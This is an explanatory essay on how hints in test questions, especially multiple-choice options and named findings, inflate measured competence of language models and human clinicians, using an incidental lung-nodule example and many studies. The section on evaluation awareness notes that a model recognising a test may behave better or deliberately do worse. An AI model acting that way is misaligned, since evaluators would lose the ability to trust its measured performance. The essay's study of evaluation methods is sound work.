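# How hints in evaluation questions inflate measured model competence

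## What is a hint in a test question, and which part of the work does it do?

Researchers measure what an AI model can do by counting how many questions it answers correctly on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. People then use the score to predict how the model would do in a clinic or a software company, where nobody has prepared the question. A hint is anything in a test question that makes the right answer easier to reach and would be absent in real use. How much a hint raises the score depends on which part of the work it does for the model.

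Suppose a man arrives at an emergency department after a car crash, and a CT scan shows three broken ribs. Near the end of the report, the radiologist mentions an 8-millimetre nodule, a small round spot, in the right lung. Most lung nodules are harmless, but a few are early cancers, so one this size usually needs another look some months later. A language model receives the patient's record. One tester asks it, "Does this patient need follow-up for the nodule?" Another tells it, "Write the discharge letter," which goes to the patient's own doctor.

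Good answers to both requests contain the same advice. The nodule is the target finding, the fact that the test item is built around. A tester who mentions it is asking a named-finding question. The letter requires unaided detection, which means the model has to report the nodule even though the request doesn't name it, locate it or indicate that it exists.

Cases like this are common. In *Incidental Findings on Computerized Tomography Images of Trauma Cases*, Kaya, Senol and colleagues (2022) found something unrelated to the injury on half of 2,385 scans. Doctors often fail to pass such findings on. Thompson and colleagues (2011), summarised in *Three Medicolegal Cases of Searching for the Stone*, found that a third of 682 emergency scans at an urban trauma centre had an incidental finding, but only 9.8% of the findings reached the discharge paperwork. For lung nodules the figure was 25%.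 Staff may have told some patients aloud, which the study could not count. Munk and colleagues, cited in the review *Diagnosis of cancer in the Emergency Department*, accepted a documented work-up or referral as well as a mention, and still got only 27%. The likely cause, according to *Incidental Computed Tomography Findings Among Traumatized Adults*, is that staff concentrate on the injuries. "I always get scared that something's going to fall through the cracks," one family doctor said in an interview for *Primary Care Physicians' Perspectives on High-Quality Discharge Summaries*.

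Hospitals now have language models draft documents of this kind, and the drafts tend to leave information out. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians who gave feedback on AI chart summaries complained about missing information more often than about invented facts. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed model-written summaries of 25 hospital stays, using software that flags possible gaps, and confirmed an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions per summary. Results look better in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, where only 6.8% of model-written summaries at a Dutch hospital scored two points or less out of five for completeness. A model that answers every question about nodules correctly could still write summaries with many omissions, or it could write fairly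 complete ones.

### Noticing, judging and reporting

To get the nodule into the letter, a model has to do three things. It has to notice the line in the scan report. It has to judge that a nodule of this size in this patient needs another look. Then it has to report it, in a letter that is mostly about ribs. The chance of success is the product:

$$P(\text{unaided}) = P(\text{notice}) \times P(\text{judge correctly} \mid \text{noticed}) \times P(\text{report} \mid \text{judged})$$

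The vertical bar means "given that". A model that notices half of such nodules, judges 90% of the noticed ones correctly and reports 95% of those succeeds in 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.95 of cases, or 43%. If we instead ask the same model whether the patient needs follow-up for the nodule, it doesn't have to notice the nodule, and any answer it gives must be about the nodule. The factors for noticing and reporting both become 1, and the score is 90%. The difference of 47 points is the hint gain, the score with a hint minus the score on the same material without it.

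A named-finding question measures only the middle one of the three factors. The 90% score would stay the same if the model noticed only one nodule in ten, although unaided detection would drop to about 9%. The score would also stay the same if the model noticed 95% of nodules but left half of them out of the letter. Unaided detection would then be 43% again, but for a different reason that needs a different fix.

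The numbers are invented, and the formula is only a way to keep track of the factors. The middle factor may differ between the two tests. Nodules that a model notices unprompted are probably the conspicuous ones, and it may judge the rest less well once someone points them out, which would lower the named score below 90%. But asking about follow-up implies that it might be needed, which could raise the score.

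Radiology researchers have divided misses in this way before. As Wu and Wolfe recount in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (2019), Kundel, Nodine and Carmody tracked the eyes of clinicians searching chest X-rays for lung nodules. In about 30% of the misses, the clinician's eyes never landed on the nodule (a search error). In 25%, they landed on it briefly and moved on (a recognition error). In the remaining 45%, the clinician looked at it for a long time or repeatedly but still did not mark it (a decision error). Search and recognition errors are failures to notice in the sense used here, so failures to notice accounted for a little over half of the misses, even though the clinicians knew they were looking for nodules.

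The proportions differ between tasks. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, a review of research on three-dimensional scans, cites work on CT lung screening that found rather few decision errors and a study of virtual colonoscopy that found almost no search errors. There is no reason to expect a fixed noticing rate for language models either. Eye tracking also can't measure noticing in a model, because the whole record enters as text. "Noticing" can only mean that the finding affects what the model writes. The practical way to estimate the noticing rate is to change the request and measure how the score changes.

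### Five kinds of hint

Each of these would make the nodule case easier:

- Answer options: "What does he need next: antibiotics, a repeat chest CT, or physiotherapy?"
- Editing of the case by someone who knew the answer: a four-sentence summary in which one sentence is about the nodule and the other forty lines of the scan report are gone.
- Naming the finding: "Does this patient need follow-up for the nodule?"
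- Announcing that something is wrong: "This draft letter leaves out something important. What is it?"
- Narrowing where to look: "Read the last paragraph of the scan report and advise."

Answer options help with every part of the work. They state the correct conclusion, reduce judging to a comparison of three candidates, and remove the decision about whether to speak up. An open-ended question, which the model answers in its own words, removes that help but may still name the nodule. Editing helps the model notice the finding. Nearly every sentence in a clinical vignette, a short written patient case prepared for teaching or testing, is there for a reason, so a reader can assume that the nodule matters because the writer kept it. Narrowing the search also helps with noticing, because the model has less text to search.

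An announcement is a subtler hint. The model still has to find the nodule, but it no longer has to work out whether there is something to find or whether the user wants to hear about it. A model that would have left the nodule out of a letter about ribs because it seemed a side issue no longer has that reason to omit it.

Most real test items combine several kinds of hint. A multiple-choice exam question about a vignette contains hints in its answer options and its editing, and often in a final sentence that directs attention to one organ. Removing one hint may change little because the others still provide the same help.

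Whether something counts as a hint depends on the use that the score is meant to predict. If a doctor has already seen the nodule and wants advice on it, naming it in the test question tells the model only what the doctor would. The same question is a strong hint if the model is supposed to write letters unsupervised. There are several possible wordings between a bare request for a letter and a direct question about the nodule, and a test that goes through them in order on the same material is a graded-hint test.

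### Hits, false alarms and base rates

A model could cover the nodule in every letter by recommending a repeat chest scan for everybody. To catch this, a test needs control cases, which are matched items without the target finding, such as one with the same crash and the same ribs but no nodule. The test then gives two numbers. The hit rate (sensitivity in medicine) is the share of items with the target finding in which the model reports it. The false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) is the share of control cases in which the model reports the finding anyway.

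A model's detection rate can be badly misleading without its false-alarm rate. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed one fact from each of a set of clinical notes and kept the intact versions as controls. They then had a language model check single notes against the transcript of the consultation. When asked for a yes-or-no verdict on whether a note was faithful and complete, the model flagged 40% of the notes with a missing fact but also 32% of the intact ones, so most of the 40% reflects a general tendency to flag notes.

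The same study shows what an explicit instruction can add. One checking prompt, in commercial use, contained a line saying that omissions were not errors. With that line deleted, the model caught 13.1% of the notes with omissions. With an instruction to report omissions in its place, it caught 25.6%, and the false-alarm rate was 12.1% either way. So the instruction produced real extra detection here, though a false alarm on one intact note in eight is a lot for a hospital to live with. A hospital could also put that sentence into every request it sends, in which case it would no longer be a hint. Elsewhere in the study a similar change bought much less. When Fox and colleagues added completeness to the instructions for checking a set of physician-labelled texts, the hit rate rose from 87.8% to 96.8% and the false-alarm rate from 52.8% to 72.9%, and the model separated good texts from bad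 ones no better than before. (Statisticians have a measure, d-prime, that combines the two rates to tell these situations apart.)

The base rate is the share of all items, in a test or in real use, that contain the target finding. It affects how likely an alarm is to be correct. If the model from the worked example has a false-alarm rate of 5% and is tested on 1,000 patients, half of whom have a nodule, it raises 215 correct alarms and 25 false ones. Nodules are rarer in practice. Blagev and colleagues, cited in *Development of a Pulmonary Nodule Service and Clinical Pathway*, found them on 9.9% of 1,000 emergency CT scans of the lung arteries. At a base rate of 10%, with its detection and false-alarm rates unchanged, the model raises 43 correct alarms and 45 false ones per 1,000 patients, so more than half of its alarms are wrong.

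Human readers' error rates also change with the setting. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancers stayed at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in one sitting, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. False alarms rose from 20% to 27%, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six readers in the laboratory. The laboratory readers also knew that they were in a study, so the base rate may not explain the whole gap, but either way the setting was an unspoken hint that there was something to find.

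A language model given each test item in a fresh session cannot learn the base rate from earlier items, so this effect on people may not carry over to it, but the arithmetic about alarms still applies. In *Comparison of Multimodal Large Language Models and Oral and Maxillofacial Radiologists*, three models found 75% to 83% of incidental findings on dental X-rays, but the researchers had enriched their set with such findings and warned against applying the figures to ordinary patients.

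### Recognition and recall

Psychologists make a related distinction between recall and recognition. In recall, a person produces the answer. In recognition, the person only has to pick out or confirm an answer they are shown. Cued recall lies between them, since the person still produces the answer but gets a reminder, such as a related word. According to one long-standing theory, recall requires a search for candidates and a decision about which one is right, while recognition requires only the decision. The search and the decision roughly correspond to noticing and judging. The theory has known exceptions, since people sometimes recall words that they failed to recognise. In a rival account, memory depends mainly on how closely the conditions at testing match those at learning. Markowitsch writes in *Memory and Self* (2013) that memory works best when the information present at learning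 is also present at retrieval.

The most useful definitions for test questions come from *Unboxing Electronic Flashcards* (Balczewski, Barrison and colleagues, 2025), a study of medical students' flashcards. It counts a card as recognition if the student selects from answers that the card lists or implies. A yes-or-no question implies its answers, so "Does this patient need follow-up for the nodule?" is a recognition item even with no options printed under it. The study also ranks cues by strength. At the strong end, the student has to name the first-choice drug of a certain class for bulimia, and the card prints two candidates. A weaker version gives the class without the candidates, and a still weaker one specifies only a "treatment". At the weak end, the card reads "bulimia =" followed by a blank, and the student has to work out what kind of answer is expected.

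Language models show a comparable gap, and a tiny cue can be enough to expose it. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave trivia questions to 16 openly available models, then supplied the first token (a word or a piece of one) of the correct answer and let the model continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token, depending on the model. A random first token lowered accuracy. Some of the gain comes from the information in the cue, because the opening letters of a name rule out most other names. But the models also continued correct openings with more confidence than comparable wrong ones, which suggests that the models already contained many of the answers. Searching over possible first characters without the answer key gained little, since the models favored their own wrong openings.

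The nodule example is only partly a memory problem, because the nodule is in the record and the model has to recall only the medical rule about following it up. Yet the same asymmetry appears when all the facts are in the input. Fox and colleagues had models score both a damaged note and the intact version. The models ranked the damaged note lower 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing, where chance is 50%. It helped to replace the open question with many closed ones, by listing the facts in the transcript and then checking the note for each. One prompt that had a model do this caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. The model made the list itself, which shows that a model can sometimes write its own cues, although it still missed most of the omissions.

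### What is not a hint

Three other problems can distort a score, and the remedies for hints do not fix them.

A model may have seen the test items during training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) documents models that, after answering one benchmark question, continue with the next ones and their answers word for word. For ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, marking every leaked item as wrong lowered the average over 20 benchmarks by 16.6 points and moved it from first to last among four models. This correction is harsh, because the model might have solved some of those items without having seen them. Such reversals seem unusual. Among the 47 models in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026), leaked items mostly raised all the scores without changing the ranking. Leakage differs from a hint because the help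 comes from the model's training rather than from the question. Newly written questions remove that help, but they can still contain all five kinds of hint.

Testers also plant misleading cues to see whether a model will follow them. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that a subject expert had chosen a particular wrong option. When a model had answered correctly without the sentence, it switched to the expert's wrong option 41.1% of the time. Such a cue lowers the score, and testers use it to measure deference. When the sentence names the right option instead, it is a hint by the definition above. Accuracy was 84.9% with that hint, compared with 49.9% with a filler sentence of similar length.

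Evaluation awareness is the ability to tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or deliberately do worse, so awareness can raise or lower its score. Awareness can also arise when an item contains no hints. Li and colleagues recall that Claude 3 Opus, an earlier Anthropic model, remarked during a retrieval test that the material might have been "inserted as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". If a tester clumsily pastes a nodule into a tidy record, the nodule could reveal the test in the same way and would then be a hint.

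## What did examiners of doctors learn about hints?

Examiners of doctors began arguing about answer options in the 1950s, when the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) introduced multiple-choice questions to its US exams. Some state medical boards objected so strongly that they stopped recognising the exams for licensing, according to *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions* (Mee, Pandian and colleagues, 2023). Critics complained that candidates could guess, and only had to recognise the right answer, not recall it. Researchers have since measured the effect of the options by asking the same questions with and without them.

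### How much the options add

Newble and colleagues (1979), in *A comparison of multiple-choice tests and free-response tests*, tested students and doctors on what a newly qualified hospital doctor needs to know. In one experiment, people answered questions in their own words, then answered the same questions with multiple-choice options. In the other, they took both kinds of test with differently worded questions. Scores were higher with options every time, and the difference was larger for junior and weaker candidates than for competent doctors.

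Much of the recent evidence comes from a British group around Amir Sam, which uses very-short-answer questions. Students read the same case and question as in a multiple-choice exam but type an answer of a few words. In the group's 2018 study, third-year students averaged 52.4% on the typed version and 69.7% with options. In a larger study at 20 UK medical schools, *Comparing single-best-answer and very-short-answer questions* (Sam and colleagues, 2019), 1,417 volunteers close to their final exams typed answers to 50 questions and then answered the same 50 with five options each. They scored 21 percentage points higher with options.

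The problem with this design is that the students had already thought about every question once. Van Wijk, Janse and colleagues (2023), in *Use of very short answer questions compared to multiple choice questions*, dealt with this by randomising the order of the two formats for 375 Dutch students in two courses. In the format each student saw first, the averages were 57.0% for typed answers and 71.2% with options in one course, and 51.6% and 70.0% in the other. So the gain of 14 to 18 points can't come from seeing the questions a second time.

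The order did matter in another way. In the first of those courses, students who had started with the options scored 72.3% on the typed version, as if the options were still there, presumably because they remembered them. Anyone who gives people a graded-hint test therefore has to put the version with the fewest hints first or use different people for each version, whereas with a model it is enough to start a fresh session for each version.

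In the best-controlled experiment, Mee and colleagues took 100 multiple-choice questions from the American licensing exam, made a copy of each without the options, and placed both versions at random in an internal medicine exam that counted towards students' grades. No student saw both versions of a question. On the 71 questions that could be marked fairly in both forms, students got 80% right with options and 65% without.

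The meta-analysis *Very short answer questions vs. multiple choice questions in health professions education* (Sher, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) pooled scores from only three studies. It found no significant difference between the two formats until it excluded one study, in which students did better on typed answers. That study's investigators had marked the typed answers by hand, so lenient marking may explain the result. The pooled scores also leave out the 20-school study and the NBME experiment, which I would give more weight than the pooled figure.

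### Positive and negative cueing

Answer options can lead someone to a right answer that they could not produce alone (positive cueing) or away from a right answer that they would otherwise have given (negative cueing). Schuwirth and colleagues examined both effects in 1996, on tests with matched content, and found that options made questions modestly but consistently easier overall.

The hint gain is what remains after the two effects partly cancel. Let *s* be the share of questions that someone answers correctly without options, *p* the share of the missed questions that the options put right, and *n* the share of the correct ones that the options spoil. Then:

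$$\text{hint gain} = (1-s)\,p - s\,n$$

If *p* is 40% and *n* is 4%, a weak student who scores 30% without options gains about 27 points, and a strong doctor who scores 80% gains about 5. The real difference of 50 points between them shrinks to 28. This is enough to explain Newble's result. Weaker candidates miss more questions, so they gain more even if the options help everyone equally on each missed question.

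In the 20-school study, *p* was 42.7%. The Dutch results were similar. When the typed version came first, Van Wijk and colleagues found positive cueing on about 20% of all questions in each course, or roughly 45% of the missed questions.

Blind guessing among five options would get only 20% of otherwise missed questions right, so it can't account for the whole effect. Mee and colleagues found evidence that it explains even less. People who guess at random should choose each option about equally often, but on average only 1% of students chose the least popular one. Most students who don't know an answer probably know enough to rule some options out.

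Options also show what kind of answer the examiner has in mind. One of the NBME questions asked for the most appropriate next step in diagnosis, and the right answer was that the patient needed no further testing. Students did very badly on it without the options. The question implies that there is a next step, and students were reminded that they could answer "no further testing" only when they saw it in the list.

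Negative cueing is less well understood. Thirteen of the 71 questions were easier without options. Mee and colleagues checked whether such questions contained one very tempting wrong option, which is the usual explanation, but found no clear sign of it.

### Does the gain matter?

Sam and colleagues concluded that multiple-choice questions can give a false impression of students' competence. Mee and colleagues, most of them at the NBME, think the two formats measure much the same ability on different scales. They point to earlier studies in which people who did well on one format also did well on the other.

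These positions are compatible. If an examiner wants to rank students, a test that adds 15 points to nearly everybody's score does little harm. But if someone reads a score of 80% as the chance that a doctor will think of the right answer unprompted, the score is too high. People often read language models' exam scores in the second way.

Multiple-choice options may also make the ranking of students somewhat less accurate. Van Wijk, van Blankenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying academic success and underperformance*, compared 902 first-year students' scores in both formats with their overall grades. Typed answers explained 61% to 67% of the variation in grades, depending on the year, and multiple-choice answers explained 44% to 58%. The grades also came from written exams, so the comparison doesn't show how the students treat patients.

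Subtracting a fixed number of points for the help that options give might work for the average of a long exam, but it would fail for single questions, because the options help a lot on some and hurt on others. It would also penalise strong candidates for help they hardly used. *Assessment of higher order cognitive skills in undergraduate education* mentions an advantage of 11 points for multiple choice and suggests that grading could allow for it. Examiners already make some allowance. In Sam, Millar and colleagues (2022), *Standard setting Very Short Answer Questions*, educators who could see the correct answers set the pass mark about 14 points lower when the questions had no options.

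### Four remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is a rule for writing questions. The Medical College of Wisconsin tells its question writers to cover the options and check whether an examinee could still produce an answer. The University of Washington's *Anatomy of a "One-Best-Answer" MCQ* (2020) contains the same rule. The rule adds no marking time and doesn't change the format's reliability, which is how consistently a test ranks the same people, on a scale from 0 to 1. But it only ensures that a good student doesn't need the options. Weaker students still use them as hints, because the exam still prints them.

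The rule is also harder to follow than it sounds. When Mee and colleagues removed the options from their 100 professionally edited questions, three physicians judged 29 of them too ambiguous to mark. A question can also pass the cover test while its case text is full of hints. In a checklist, Boston University (2025) warns question writers against cues to the right answer, but tells them to include only the information needed to answer the question. The second instruction makes for a clear exam, but candidates then have less need to work out which details matter.

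Another remedy is to offer more options. In extended-matching questions, several cases share one long list of options. Schuwirth and colleagues (1996), in *Computerized long-menu questions as an alternative to open-ended questions in computerized assessment*, developed a computerised version designed to avoid cueing while keeping the scoring automatic. Long lists make questions harder and probably reduce lucky guesses, and a computer can mark the answers immediately. However, they take more testing time, and candidates can still recognise the answer. They may also be worse at identifying students who need help. A study cited by van Wijk and colleagues (2026) found that extended-matching questions identified poor performers less effectively than ordinary multiple choice across several exams.

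Very-short-answer questions have no list of options. Software saves marking time by accepting answers that match a prepared list, so a teacher looks only at the rest. Marking the 20-school test took clinicians 24.5 hours, or 1.25 seconds per answer, and cost £2,655. The Dutch teachers needed about two minutes per question to mark a whole year group's answers. Automatic marking could reduce the time further. In the NBME experiment, a system based on a language model agreed with human markers on 98% of the answers.

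With the same number of questions, typed answers usually give more reliable scores than multiple choice. Reliability was 0.73 for typed answers and 0.69 for multiple choice in the 20-school study, and 0.74 against 0.57 and 0.87 against 0.83 in the two Dutch courses. But students in the NBME experiment took 27% longer over each typed answer, so a multiple-choice exam can fit more questions into the same time. Mee and colleagues calculated that the extra questions would raise the 0.69 to 0.74 and eliminate the difference. The same correction raises the Dutch multiple-choice figures to about 0.63 and 0.86, which leaves typed answers clearly ahead in one course and about level in the other. Schuwirth and Van Der Vleuten (2004) had advised examiners to use open-ended questions only for what multiple choice cannot test, because of the loss of reliability and the extra work. That advice now looks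 too strict for answers of a few words.

In a key-feature problem, the candidate reads a short case and answers questions only about the few decisions that the outcome depends on, either in writing or by choosing from a long list. Written answers take time to mark. A reliable exam needs many cases, because a doctor who handles one case well may handle the next one badly, and a panel has to agree on the important decisions in each case. The format tests judgment well, but its questions reveal which decisions are important, and a doctor seeing a patient has to work that out without the hint.

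### From written cases to patients

Unlike these studies, *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (Peabody and colleagues, 2000) examined what doctors did in the clinic. Trained actors made unannounced visits to 20 doctors at two American veterans' hospitals, presenting eight cases that covered four common conditions. The same doctors also worked through written vignettes of the same cases. The researchers scored the visits, the vignettes and the medical records of the visits against one list of things a good doctor should do.

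The doctors did 76.2% of those things with the actors and 71.0% on the vignettes, and the records showed 65.6%. A follow-up at four sites gave 73%, 68% and 63% (UCSF, 2004). The records were lowest, probably because doctors don't write down everything they do.

The written cases slightly underestimated what the doctors did, the opposite of what we would expect from hints. But the doctors had to say for themselves what they would ask, examine and order, rather than pick from multiple-choice options. A person in the room may also prompt questions that a written case doesn't.

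How far to trust the method is disputed. The review *Clinical vignette-based surveys* concludes that vignettes measure some aspects of care better than medical records do, and they are certainly quicker and cheaper than actors. But the headline figures are averages over groups of doctors, and two averages can agree even if the vignettes predict individual doctors' performance poorly. There is also commercial interest in the result. TRC Healthcare's *Journal of the American Medical Association (2000)*, a web page promoting patient simulations, presents the trial as a test of a commercial vignette product and gives the number of physicians as over 100, although the trial scored 20.

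The more serious limitation for measuring unaided detection is that the actor and the vignette present the same problem. The doctor's score depends mostly on how well the doctor deals with the patient's complaint, so the trial can't show how often doctors would miss a finding unrelated to it.

### The gorilla in the scan

In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search chest CT scans for lung nodules. They had inserted a matchbox-sized picture of a gorilla, far larger than a typical nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the 24 (83%) did not report it. Eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it.

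Afterwards the researchers showed the radiologists a still image containing the gorilla and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. All 24 saw it. Detection was 17% without a hint and 100% with one, a hint gain of 83 points. With the hint, the radiologists knew that something might be odd and had a much smaller area to search.

Radiologists have reason to look for diseases but not for a gorilla, so nobody should expect them to miss 83% of real incidental findings. The experiment also used only one gorilla, in one scan. But it does show that an expert who can easily recognise something may still not report it unprompted.

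A comparison between models and doctors can mislead if only one side gets a hint. Suppose a study asks a model whether a scan shows a nodule, then compares its hit rate with how often radiologists noticed the nodule while reading the same scan for broken ribs during a normal shift. The model could come out ahead merely because someone told it what to look for. If the radiologists get the direct question and the model gets only the scan, the comparison could favor the radiologists instead. A fair comparison gives both the same scan and the same request, and counts false alarms for both.

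## How much of a model's exam score comes from the answer options?

When a company announces that its model has passed a medical exam, the exam was usually multiple choice. The simplest way to allow for the help that options give is the correction for guessing. It assumes that a candidate either knows the answer or picks at random. With four options, a quarter of the random picks are right, so a candidate who knows a share *k* of the answers gets

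$$\text{score} = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \quad\text{which gives}\quad k = \frac{\text{score} - 0.25}{0.75}$$

A model that scores 85% would know 80% of the answers, and the options would have added only 5 points.

The assumption fails as soon as a candidate can rule out an option. Let *g* be the chance of picking the right option on a question that the candidate could not have answered without the options. The formula becomes

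$$k = \frac{\text{score} - g}{1 - g}$$

If the model can always eliminate one wrong option, *g* is a third, and a score of 85% means that it knows 77.5% of the answers. If it can eliminate two, *g* is a half and the figure is 70%. If *g* is two thirds, the figure is 55%. The score alone doesn't tell us which of these is right. (The formula also leaves out negative cueing.)

So testers have to measure the effect of the options directly. They can show a model only the options or only the question.

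### Options without a question

In *It is Too Many Options*, Singh, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) built FreeMedQA, a set of medical questions, each with a multiple-choice and a free-response version. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, models released between 2022 and 2024. In one experiment, they masked more and more of the question text until none was left. At that point, free-response scores had fallen to nearly zero, but multiple-choice scores were still 6.7 points above chance on average, and GPT-4o scored 37.3%.

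Later models do better at answering from the options alone. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, gave GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, all from 2025, only the four options of medical exam questions. The models typically picked the right one 40% to 50% of the time. Some of this accuracy probably comes from the style of the options, since a question writer may word the correct one more carefully than the others.

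Options can also reveal what the question was. If three of them are tuberculosis drugs and the fourth is the vitamin that prevents a side effect of one of those drugs, the question isn't hard to guess. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested this in *From Small to Large* by showing 12 models only the options and asking them to write the missing question. The best models succeeded about a quarter of the time. A check of 120 successful reconstructions suggests that the models inferred the questions rather than recalling them from a memorised exam. In two runs, another language model rated 107 of the 120 as inferable from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge, and found none that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original.

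*Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025) tested models and physicians on the Glianorex, an organ invented for the study. Leading language models wrote textbooks and four-option multiple-choice questions about it. The physicians scored 27%, close to the 25% expected from blind guessing, while the models averaged 64%. The correction for guessing turns the models' score into an estimate that they knew 52% of the facts, even though those facts were made up.

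One weakness is that language models wrote the exam. A model may be good at spotting which option another model would write as the correct one, and an exam written by people might contain fewer clues. But the same options barely helped the physicians, so options can help a model much more than a person. Models fine-tuned on medical text also beat their base versions on the English exam but not on the French one, perhaps because the fine-tuning had taught them patterns in English exam questions.

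In another experiment, Cocchieri and colleagues replaced the correct option with "None of the provided options". This separates candidates who know the answer, and can see that it is missing, from those who look for the most plausible option and choose a wrong one. Scores also fell in an earlier, similar test by Bedi and colleagues, published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2025, which used the wording "None of the other answers". In the newer study, this change lowered scores more than any other. GPT-5-mini scored about 90% on most multiple-choice versions of the questions but 64% on this one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55%.

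These drops don't all reflect missing knowledge. MedGemma 4B, a small medical model from Google, scored only 6%, far below the 25% expected from random guessing. It must have been avoiding the "none" option. Larger models may avoid it too, to a lesser degree, so the test probably overstates how much they depend on seeing the right answer.

### Questions without options

Removing the options and keeping the question is a more relevant test for predicting performance in real use. On FreeMedQA, the three models lost an average of 39.4 points when they had to answer in their own words. Human test-takers lost 22.3 points, close to the 21 that British medical students lost in the 20-school study.

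Nananukul and Kejriwal ran the most recent comparison in September 2026, on 2,576 questions from an American licensing exam, an Indian entrance exam and a board-preparation question bank. Without the options, the average score of their 12 models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Correcting for guessing would have lowered it only to 76%. The net gain from adding the options was about 64% of the questions that the models missed without them. For the American students in the previous section, who scored 80% with options and 65% without, it was 43%. The exams were different, so this is only a loose comparison, but it is consistent with FreeMedQA's finding that models gain more from options than people do.

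GPT-5.6 Luna, released in July 2026 and the newest model in any of these studies, lost the least of the 12 models when the options were removed, falling from 89.8% to 65.9%. It was level with Qwen 3.7 Plus (89.6%) with options but five points ahead without them. MedGemma 27B beat two much larger general models, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, with options but fell behind both without them. The examiners' defence that options leave the ranking mostly intact is therefore weaker for language models, at least when a buyer is choosing between models with similar scores.

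Two other studies found much smaller effects. When Cocchieri and colleagues removed the options, three large models scored 4 to 5 points below their best multiple-choice results. Three small medical models scored 5 to 9 points higher without options. Wrong options can apparently lower a small model's score more than the right option raises it.

In *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios*, Bajwa, Hoyt and colleagues (2026) removed only the closing question and its list of up to ten options from 162 patient cases. Clinicians marked the models' open-ended answers. DeepSeek R1 got 140 cases right with the options and 131 without them, while Gemini 3 Pro went from 147 to 144.

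| Study | Models (release) | Change without options | What counted as a correct free answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B (2022–2024) | −39 points | A language model decided |
| Nananukul and Kejriwal | 12 models (July 2024 to July 2026) | −31 points on average, −24 to −40 by model | Same answer as the key, according to a language model |
| Cocchieri and colleagues, large models | GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B (2025) | −4 to −5 points | Closest to the correct option, or accepted on a second check |
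| Cocchieri and colleagues, small models | Llama3-Med42-8B, MediPhi-3.8B, MedGemma 4B (2024–2025) | +5 to +9 points | As above |
| Bajwa and colleagues | DeepSeek R1 (January 2025), Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | −6 and −2 points | Same diagnosis or a clear synonym, according to clinicians |

### Why the estimates differ so much

The disagreement must come from how the researchers ran the tests, rather than from the use of newer models. MedGemma 4B appears in two of the studies, both of which used questions from the same American and Indian exams. Without the options, it loses 40 points in one study and gains at least 5 in the other.

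Some exam questions, such as "Which of the following statements is true?", can't be answered without their options. Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the options and describe no step for removing or rewriting such questions. Cocchieri and colleagues had a language model rewrite the final sentence of each question so that the question made sense without options, and dropped those that couldn't be rewritten this way. This removed more than a quarter of the Indian questions but only 14 of the 1,273 American ones. Unanswerable questions could therefore account for a good part of the 36-point drop that Nananukul and Kejriwal found on the Indian exam. They can't account for much of the 29-point drop on the American exam, although clumsy wording might have made some of the American questions harder.

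The marking rules also differ. Nananukul and Kejriwal used a language model to judge whether each free answer was the same as the answer key. Cocchieri and colleagues' grader was given all four options and matched the free answer to the one it most resembled. The options can therefore still raise a model's score, because a vague answer that would fail against the key alone can pass if it is closer to the correct option than to the three wrong ones. This could explain why small models, which presumably give less precise answers, did so well when answering in their own words.

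It is hard to say which rule is better. A veterinarian agreed with 49 of the grader's 50 verdicts in the first study, and human annotators agreed with 95.5% of 300 matches in the second. The veterinarian called the one other verdict borderline because the grader had accepted DNA damage in general as an answer when the key named breaks in double-stranded DNA. A stricter grader could reasonably have rejected that answer, and a few hundred decisions like that would move a model's score by many points.

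The 31-point average has another problem. Nananukul and Kejriwal's cost records suggest that more than the options changed between the two settings, although they write that nothing else did. MedGemma 27B used about 1,600 tokens per question with options and about 180 without, including the text of the question itself. Longer prompts explain some of the difference, since the multiple-choice runs also included a set of questions about research abstracts. But 180 tokens leave hardly any room for reasoning. The two MedGemma models and Qwen 3.5 9B had the largest drops in accuracy, between 37 and 40 points, and also the largest drops in token use, around 90%. Nananukul and Kejriwal take the MedGemma result to mean that medically trained models rely more on the options. But at least part of the drop may have occurred because these models reasoned before answering when they were given options and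 answered immediately when they weren't.

Bajwa and colleagues found only small drops, but they ran both models through Perplexity, an AI search engine, and the free-response answers came with about 20 references each. The models may have looked up what they could not recall, and the exam questions are public. The prompt without options also asked for a diagnosis and a list of alternatives, which suits diagnostic cases better than many other exam questions. Still, the result shows that a strong model may hardly need the options when it has a well-written case and a search engine.

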